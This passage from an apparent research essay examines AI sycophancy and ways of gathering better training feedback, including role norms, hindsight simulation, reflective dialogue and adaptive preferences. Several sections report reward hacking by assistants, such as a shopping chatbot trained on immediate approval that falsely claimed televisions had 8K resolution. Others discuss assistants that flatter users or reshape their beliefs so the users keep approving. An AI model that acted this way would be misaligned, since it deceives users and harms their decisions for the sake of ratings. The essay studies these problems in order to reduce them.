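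So a mediocre predictor could still be used to train a fairly honest assistant, if it was about equally accurate across subjects. Its average accuracy would not show whether it almost always spotted false statements of fact but missed nearly half of the cases involving vague praise. Such a difference is plausible, since the AI graders in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study often disagreed even about which of two answers was more agreeable.

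Knowing more about the founder should improve the prediction, but it could also bias it, since user profiles made models more sycophantic in the same study. A model told that she is proud of her cooking and nervous about money may infer that she would want reassurance, although the profile is better evidence of what she would enjoy than of what she would want. A developer could reduce this risk by first asking the predictor which facts the founder is missing, without showing it her choice, and then asking how those facts would change her mind.

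### Judging an answer by the assistant's role

The prediction would matter less if the assistant had a duty to mention the retention figure regardless of what the founder would want. We would expect an accountant who noticed that figure to raise it with any client. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for this kind of standard in AI: systems should follow norms that suit their social roles, instead of trying to satisfy the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

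They argue, in part, that preferences change and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what aligning a system with one person's preferences would mean. They also point out that the usual theory of rational choice does not test whether preferences are acceptable, so someone who consistently prefers comfortable falsehoods can count as rational under it.

For training, this would change the question annotators answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current methods confuse people's judgements about a particular norm with their preferences all things considered. An annotator who picks the better of two replies to the founder may be weighing accuracy, warmth and length together. If the developer instead asked whether each reply did what a competent business adviser should do, an annotator who enjoyed the flattering reply could still mark it down. Experts on what advisers should do would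 also be easier to find than experts on what this founder would want with perfect knowledge.

The right amount of praise would also depend on the assistant's role. A companion app could reasonably cheer up a user after a bad day, while a tool for checking financial plans should rarely comment on the user's talent. The right amount is harder to judge for a general-purpose assistant, because the founder may want criticism at one point in a chat and support at another.

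Norms don't remove the disagreement about values. People who agree that an assistant should be a good adviser may disagree about whether good advisers encourage their clients, and an expert's idea of professional behaviour may suit the profession better than the client. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms and agree on them. That would give the norms more authority than a company's preferences, but they offer this as a research agenda, not a finished procedure. Preferences would also still influence the norms, since people will negotiate partly according to what they like.

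Idealized judgement could still help to choose the norms. Hare imagines an "archangel" who has full information and no human weaknesses, and asks how he would bring up ordinary children. The archangel would instil good general principles that they could break only with great reluctance. If they tried to calculate the best action every time, they would lack the time and information and would deceive themselves in their own favour. He would also teach them to think critically when principles conflict or a case is very unusual. He would choose the principles by how well they worked in the situations the children were likely to meet, giving little weight to far-fetched ones.

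An assistant faces similar limits when it guesses at the founder's deeper wishes, and it has been trained by people who may enjoy its flattery. A principle such as "do not praise work without grounds" would sometimes deny a nervous person encouragement that would have helped. Hare would accept that loss if making exceptions to prevent it led to worse answers in a larger number of cases. A developer could partly test whether it does by comparing an assistant trained on the plain principle with one trained to make exceptions.

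### What developers have written down

Developers already combine these standards in the documents that describe how their assistants should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about someone's well-being is, which is a norm taken from a role. Anthropic judges whether reliance is acceptable partly by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to an idealized preference. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming and so might endorse relying on Claude to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills might not.

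OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on describing the assistant's role. When users ask for criticism of their ideas or work, OpenAI wants the assistant to be a firm sounding board rather than hand out praise. The assistant may sympathize with a user's opinion, but should not change its own position just to agree. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance to support users' relationships with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. An assistant can follow most of this without working out what the founder would want under ideal conditions. She asked for criticism of a plan, so it should tell her that nothing in the plan supports the two-year figure.

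Anthropic and OpenAI each write the standard for their own assistants, and users can object to the results but have no vote on the standard. AI systems do much of the work of applying it. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, and OpenAI uses fit with the Model Spec as one of its reward signals. In each conversation, the assistant then has to apply what it learned in training.

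An assistant that follows the sounding-board norm too rigidly may criticize someone who only wanted to share good news. An assistant that follows what users would endorse on reflection can adapt to that person, but it can also wrongly conclude that the founder, who comes back every night for praise, would endorse the habit if she thought about it. The developer can check that conclusion only by giving some users information and time to think, and then asking them.

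## Collecting feedback after reflection or after the outcome is known

The founder picked the flattering answer before she checked her retention figure or spent any money. A developer could ask her again after she has done either. Researchers have tried showing people the consequences of an answer, talking them through their own standards, asking them where their judgement comes from, and training them to apply a particular standard. These methods can change what people say, but the clearest evidence so far that they improve feedback comes from tasks where the researchers already knew the right answer.

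| Method | What the person sees before or while judging | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | What happened, or would probably have happened, after someone used the answer | A rating, or a choice between two answers |
| Reflective dialogue | Examples, and a language model's guesses about the standard the person is applying | The whole conversation, which a model then uses to score new cases |
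| Reflexive annotation | Questions about how the person's background affects the judgement | A rating, the passages behind it and the reasons |
| A changed interface | A lesson, a displayed score or a reworded question | An ordinary choice |

### Foresight and hindsight

People who rate advice as soon as they read it have to guess how well it will work, and the advice itself can affect their guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to value an answer. Its *foresight value* is the benefit a person expects after reading it. Its *hindsight value* is the expected benefit calculated from a separate model of the world, which the answer cannot influence.

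Suppose launching the company would earn the founder $100,000 if customers stayed for two years and lose her $50,000 if they didn't. The real chance that they will stay is 20%, so launching loses her $20,000 on average. If flattery convinces her that the chance is 80%, she expects to gain $70,000. The critical answer persuades her not to launch, so she neither gains nor loses money. By foresight value, the flattering answer is $70,000 better than the critical one, but by hindsight value it is $20,000 worse. An assistant trained on her immediate ratings can therefore earn a higher score just by raising her hopes.

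Liang and colleagues call their alternative *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. It works in four steps:

1. A real or simulated user asks the assistant for advice and decides what to do.
2. A world model, which can be another language model, simulates what happens next. Developers can leave the conversation out of its input so that the assistant's claims do not affect the result.
3. An evaluator, who may be a person or a language model, sees the conversation and the simulated outcome, and picks the better of two such interactions.
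4. The developer trains the assistant on these choices in the usual way, with or without a separate reward model.

The simulation can contain mistakes without giving the assistant a reason to mislead the user, but those mistakes still affect the training. If the world model also put the chance of two-year retention at 80%, launching would look like a good decision and the flattering answer would again score higher.

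The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the further ahead the simulation runs, the closer the evaluator's choices get to those of someone who sees every consequence. Suppose each month counts for 90% as much as the month before, and the best possible month is worth 1 point more than the worst. If the evaluator sees only the first month, later months could change the comparison by up to 9 points. If the evaluator sees 21 months, later months could change it by only about 1.1 points. A three-month simulation of the founder's company might show a growing list of customers and stop before they began to leave.

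### The shopping adviser

Liang and colleagues tested the method on a chatbot that advised shoppers. In each case, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored the customer's true utility as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
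- −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement
- for a product that did meet it, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so that the cheapest suitable product scored 1

Ordinary training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell. The table gives results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model in an experiment where the customer learned only part of what happened after the purchase. The satisfaction scale runs from −1 to 1.

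| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none of them did. The same general pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and online courses.

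Training on shopping also slightly changed how the models behaved on other tasks. One test measures how far a model's answers shift when the user's preferences change, with a lower score meaning less sycophancy. Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight. Both changes were in the expected direction but small.

The training feedback in these experiments came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. It played the customer, made the purchases and chose between the interactions, and in the main experiments it also simulated the outcomes. The results show what happens when an assistant learns to please a simulated customer who has no other source of information. A real shopper could look up the television's resolution, so the experiments may overstate how badly ordinary training would turn out.

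The researchers then tried two finished chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Everyone also gave a second rating. The researchers used the choice to keep or return the product to measure regret.

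| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful chatbot. The drop in the second rating is not very surprising, because the participants had just learned that the product failed the one requirement they were given. They also spent no money of their own. The utility scores are better evidence, since they show that real people acted on the false claims. But nobody trained a chatbot on the participants' hindsight ratings, so the study doesn't show how well human hindsight would work as training data.

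Raters with hindsight could catch vague praise that fact-checking would miss, because a simulation could still show the founder running out of money after believing the praise. However, a start-up is much harder to simulate than a shopper's choice among three televisions, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need to adapt to more complicated situations. Hindsight also helps little when flattery has no visible consequences for the user, such as praise for a poem the user never shows anyone. When a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the consequences may fall on the friend, who never rates the answer.

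### Real outcomes and later ratings

Developers can sometimes use real outcomes without waiting for them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training on events whose results are already known. The model gets only the information available before a certain date and predicts whether something will happen, and its reward depends on what happened. A real outcome adds new evidence, whereas an AI judge that rereads the prediction has only the information the model had.

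A developer could likewise collect old business plans, ask the assistant to estimate each company's chance of survival, and score the estimates against what happened. This would teach the assistant to be realistic about retention, but not how to tell a nervous person the news.

In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters ranked pieces of advice while imagining that someone had followed them for several months. This may make raters think harder about consequences, but it still relies on their foresight, so it is no substitute for feedback collected after the outcome is known.

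People can also rate an assistant again after using its advice for a while. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot were initially 0.86 standard deviations more willing to recommend it than a control group was to recommend its own activity. Two weeks later, the difference was 0.32. The chatbot group also felt less accountable for their goals than before.

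Other reactions last longer. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup. Right after the session, 61.7% of the chatbot's users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of a control group. A week later, the figures among people who replied were 55.7% and 22.8%.

A later rating isn't necessarily better. People may become less enthusiastic about advice because they found out it was poor, or because they forgot what was good about it. The breakup study also found that distress stayed lower, which is better evidence that the session helped than the ratings are.

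### Talking through a standard

Someone who objects to flattery may not have decided where encouragement ends and flattery begins. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that helps people work out such a standard in conversation. It asks them to think about only a few examples, which is much less than the full information that some philosophical theories require.

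In the first study, 21 people described what they considered respectful behaviour in a simple game where characters gathered apples from orchards with different owners. They judged several examples and explained their judgements. A language model, GPT-3.5, then listed features they might be relying on and suggested others to consider. If this changed someone's definition, they could go through the examples again. Participants then answered a question about the case for which the model's probabilities of "respectful" and "disrespectful" were closest. Finally, the model used the whole conversation to judge new cases, serving as a reward model for that person.

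The participants then labelled 50 scenarios. The personal reward models had a balanced accuracy of 68% on these labels, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. Balanced accuracy weights both labels equally, however common each is. In a second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

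The dialogue was most useful when people disagreed and had labelled few examples. In the first study, small conventional models trained on 30 of each person's labels reached only 59%. In the second, people agreed more, and similar models trained on five times as many examples per person reached 79% and beat the dialogue.

Some people changed their minds. Seven of the 21 people in the first study and one of the nine in the second went through the examples again. In interviews, some participants said the system's suggestions had led them to consider new features of respect. But participants labelled the scenarios only after the dialogue, so the studies don't show how many labels changed. The reward models became better at predicting what people thought after the conversation, but the accuracy figures don't measure whether people's views had improved.

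That is a serious weakness if the system can influence the answer. For example, the system might suggest to the founder that good advisers always build confidence. She might then revise her definition of flattery, label the praise as good advice and confirm the system's prediction. A developer could check for this by randomly assigning people to dialogues that make opposite suggestions. If the two groups ended up with very different standards, those standards would be coming from the dialogue rather than from what people already believed.

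### Asking where a judgement comes from

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowd workers to examine how their own lives affected their judgements, a practice the researchers call *reflexive annotating*. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected them. They then rated the fairness of a job advert and a skincare advert, highlighted the passages that mattered to them, and linked each passage to a part of their identity. The task took 32 minutes on average.

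The skincare advert promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took the same line to mean that she was not pretty enough for society. A rating alone would not have recorded either reason. The first response would help a developer worried about flattery, because it suggests that the line appealed to an insecurity, as flattery did in Chan and Sengupta's experiments.

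Some workers also reconsidered their judgements. One had rated the job advert "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers might exclude people who spoke English fluently as a second language. She had already given her rating, so a dataset that kept only that rating would not have recorded the change. To record it, a developer would have to ask for a new rating after the reflection.

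The study had no comparison group and did not test whether reflection improved anyone's judgement. Some workers wrote only a word or two, while others found it painful to revisit discrimination or uncomfortable to discuss their privilege. People may also invent their reasons, as some did in Wu's choice-blindness experiment. The method is probably best for a small number of difficult cases, where somebody will read the explanations.

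### Teaching people to apply a standard

A founder who picks the answer she likes may not be answering the question the developer had in mind. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether lessons and wording could change which standard people apply. They taught people a delivery game with known scores and asked them to compare pairs of routes.

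People could judge a route by the points it collected or by how close the decisions made along it came to the best available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket is a poor decision either way.

The researchers tried several changes and measured whether people's choices moved towards the intended standard. They also measured whether a reward function learned from those choices led to near-perfect play more often than one learned from a control group's choices.

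| Change | Did choices move towards the standard? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each route's score on the standard | Yes, for both standards | Yes, for both |
| Teaching the standard | Yes, for both | For decision quality, but not for points |
| Teaching it, then asking about a different game | Only for points | Yes, for both |
| Rewording the question | A little for both, but reliably only for points | Yes, for both |

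The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded questions asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. The first change involved about 40 people per group, and the others only nine or ten.

Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers wrote one question to make people consider where each route was likely to lead. It reliably moved their choices towards decision quality, which a different question was meant to target.

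Of the three kinds of experiment, only these show that changing how people give feedback can produce a better reward function by an outside standard. The researchers had such a standard because they set the game's scores themselves. They did not test language-model answers, which have no known scores. If a developer asked the founder which answer gave better business advice, instead of which she preferred, someone who knows the business would still need to check some of her choices.

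Telling people what their feedback is for might also change it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms. If the founder knew her click would shape how an assistant treated thousands of people, she might apply her objection to flattery more strictly. Her click would then match her stated disapproval more closely, even where that disapproval was mistaken.

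### When the assistant produces the approval

A problem for every method of collecting feedback later is that the assistant may have changed people in the meantime. In Sharma and colleagues' data, for example, users who adopted false beliefs tended to keep approving of the conversations that had confirmed those beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues show why later feedback can make this worse. In their example, Bob is converted to conspiracy theories. If he rates each step as it happens, converting him raises the total rating only in a long enough interaction, because he objects to the first step. If he rates everything at the end, he also approves of the first step, so converting him raises the total even in a single-step interaction. They argue that standard training from human feedback resembles rating at the end, because people compare answers after reading them.

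Hindsight simulation does not solve Bob's problem. Liang and colleagues assume that the user's underlying preferences stay fixed while the user learns what happened. That is reasonable for a shopper who needs an 8K television before and after buying one, but less so for a founder whose assistant has spent months telling her that brave people don't worry about savings. She could lose her savings, know exactly why and still approve of the advice.

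Even ordinary use may change how people judge an assistant. After a week of asking chatbots for advice, people in *Tailored to you* (2026) were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. With two of the three versions of the chatbot, they had also become less comfortable asking other people. This could be a reasonable response to good advice, but a rating at the end of the week comes from someone whose attitude to advice has shifted.

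People can also persuade themselves to approve of an answer without the assistant's help. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. The founder may therefore rate the flattering answer highly the next day partly because she picked it.

The philosopher Jon Elster studied a related process in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences like the fox's *adaptive*, because they adjust to what is available without the person intending it. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want something else and from learning through experience. If the founder cannot get her old job back, she may decide she never liked it. She would then report no regret about leaving, though she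 might have reported a lot if the job were still open.

Elster's account suggests a test, since an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change. Someone who has used only flattering assistants might say that criticism is useless. A developer could give her a good critical assistant for a month and then let her choose which kind to use. If she kept the critical one, her earlier approval of flattery probably reflected what she was used to. If she went back to the flattering one, that would be some evidence that her preference was settled, although a month might not be long enough to undo a habit.

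Returning to the person's earlier preferences is not always safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that followed his earlier preferences would push him into that life and keep him there. The founder could likewise discover that she dislikes running a company, and her later judgement would then deserve attention because experience had changed it.

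Kanwal and Tran nevertheless make later approval one condition of acceptable influence. They require that:

dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the person's final preferences ≤ a set limit

A person's dissatisfaction is high if, looking back, they would prefer some readily available alternative. On its own, a requirement to keep dissatisfaction low rewards thorough manipulation, because Bob won't be dissatisfied if the assistant has fully changed his preferences. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including a limit on how far and how fast an assistant may change someone's preferences compared with a baseline, and a rule that the assistant should not be expected to increase errors in the factual beliefs behind those preferences.

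Suppose the founder expects customers to stay for 20 months when the true figure is 12, and flattery raises her estimate to 24. She may be delighted with the answer afterwards, but her error has grown from 8 months to 12, so the answer breaks the rule about beliefs. An assistant that left her estimate alone but gradually made her care less about losing money would not break that rule. The limit on preference change might rule this out, if the developer could measure the change and had chosen a sensible baseline. The paper doesn't settle how to do either, and it doesn't test any of its conditions on people.

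Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter condition, that an assistant may influence people only if the result would be at least as good as having no assistant under every set of preferences they might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that this would often leave the assistant doing nothing. As a weaker check, a developer could ask people for their views both before and after the assistant influences them. If the founder says in advance that she wants to hear about weak figures, and a month later is still glad she heard about hers, it is harder to dismiss her approval as something the assistant produced.

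### Three ratings of the same answer

Suppose the founder rates the flattering answer three times on a seven-point scale. She gives it a 6 as soon as she reads it. The next day she sees records showing that customers of similar companies stay 12 months on average, and she gives it a 2. By then she has signed a lease, so she launches anyway. Eighteen months later a competitor has closed, her company is barely surviving, and she gives the answer a 5 because she would never have dared to start without it.

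| Rating | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 6, straight away | She liked the answer | Whether she noticed the flattery, and whether the praise was deserved |
| 2, the next day | She withdraws her approval when she learns a relevant fact | Whether she would reject all praise, or only praise that hid this problem |
| 5, after 18 months | She is fairly content with how things turned out | Whether it was good advice, and whether she has adapted to a choice she can't reverse |

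The second rating is the best guide to how a reward model should score this answer. It reflects information the assistant could have given her at the time, and the competitor's bad luck had not yet affected it. The first rating is useful for learning what tone she enjoys. The third would be more informative alongside ratings from many other founders, since luck tends to average out over a large group.

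Luck averages out only if the unlucky founders also reply. Suppose 100 founders launch after reading the same flattering answer. The 30 whose companies survive rate the answer 6, and the 70 whose companies fail rate it 2, so the true average is 3.2. If all 30 survivors reply but only 14 of the others do, the average rises to 4.7. A critical answer with an average of 4 would then wrongly appear worse than the flattering one.

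The developer would also have to find out why the ratings changed. To separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the delay, it could show some founders the retention records the next day while others only waited. A third group could give their first rating on the second day, so that they had no earlier choice to defend. For the 18-month rating, the developer would need a comparison group of founders who had received the critical answer.

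Many of those founders would never have launched, so they would have little to report. Similarly, in Liang and colleagues' human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their second rating. Real outcomes therefore provide much more evidence about advice to go ahead than about advice to hold back. A simulation could estimate what the cautious founders missed, but nobody could check the estimate because their companies never opened.
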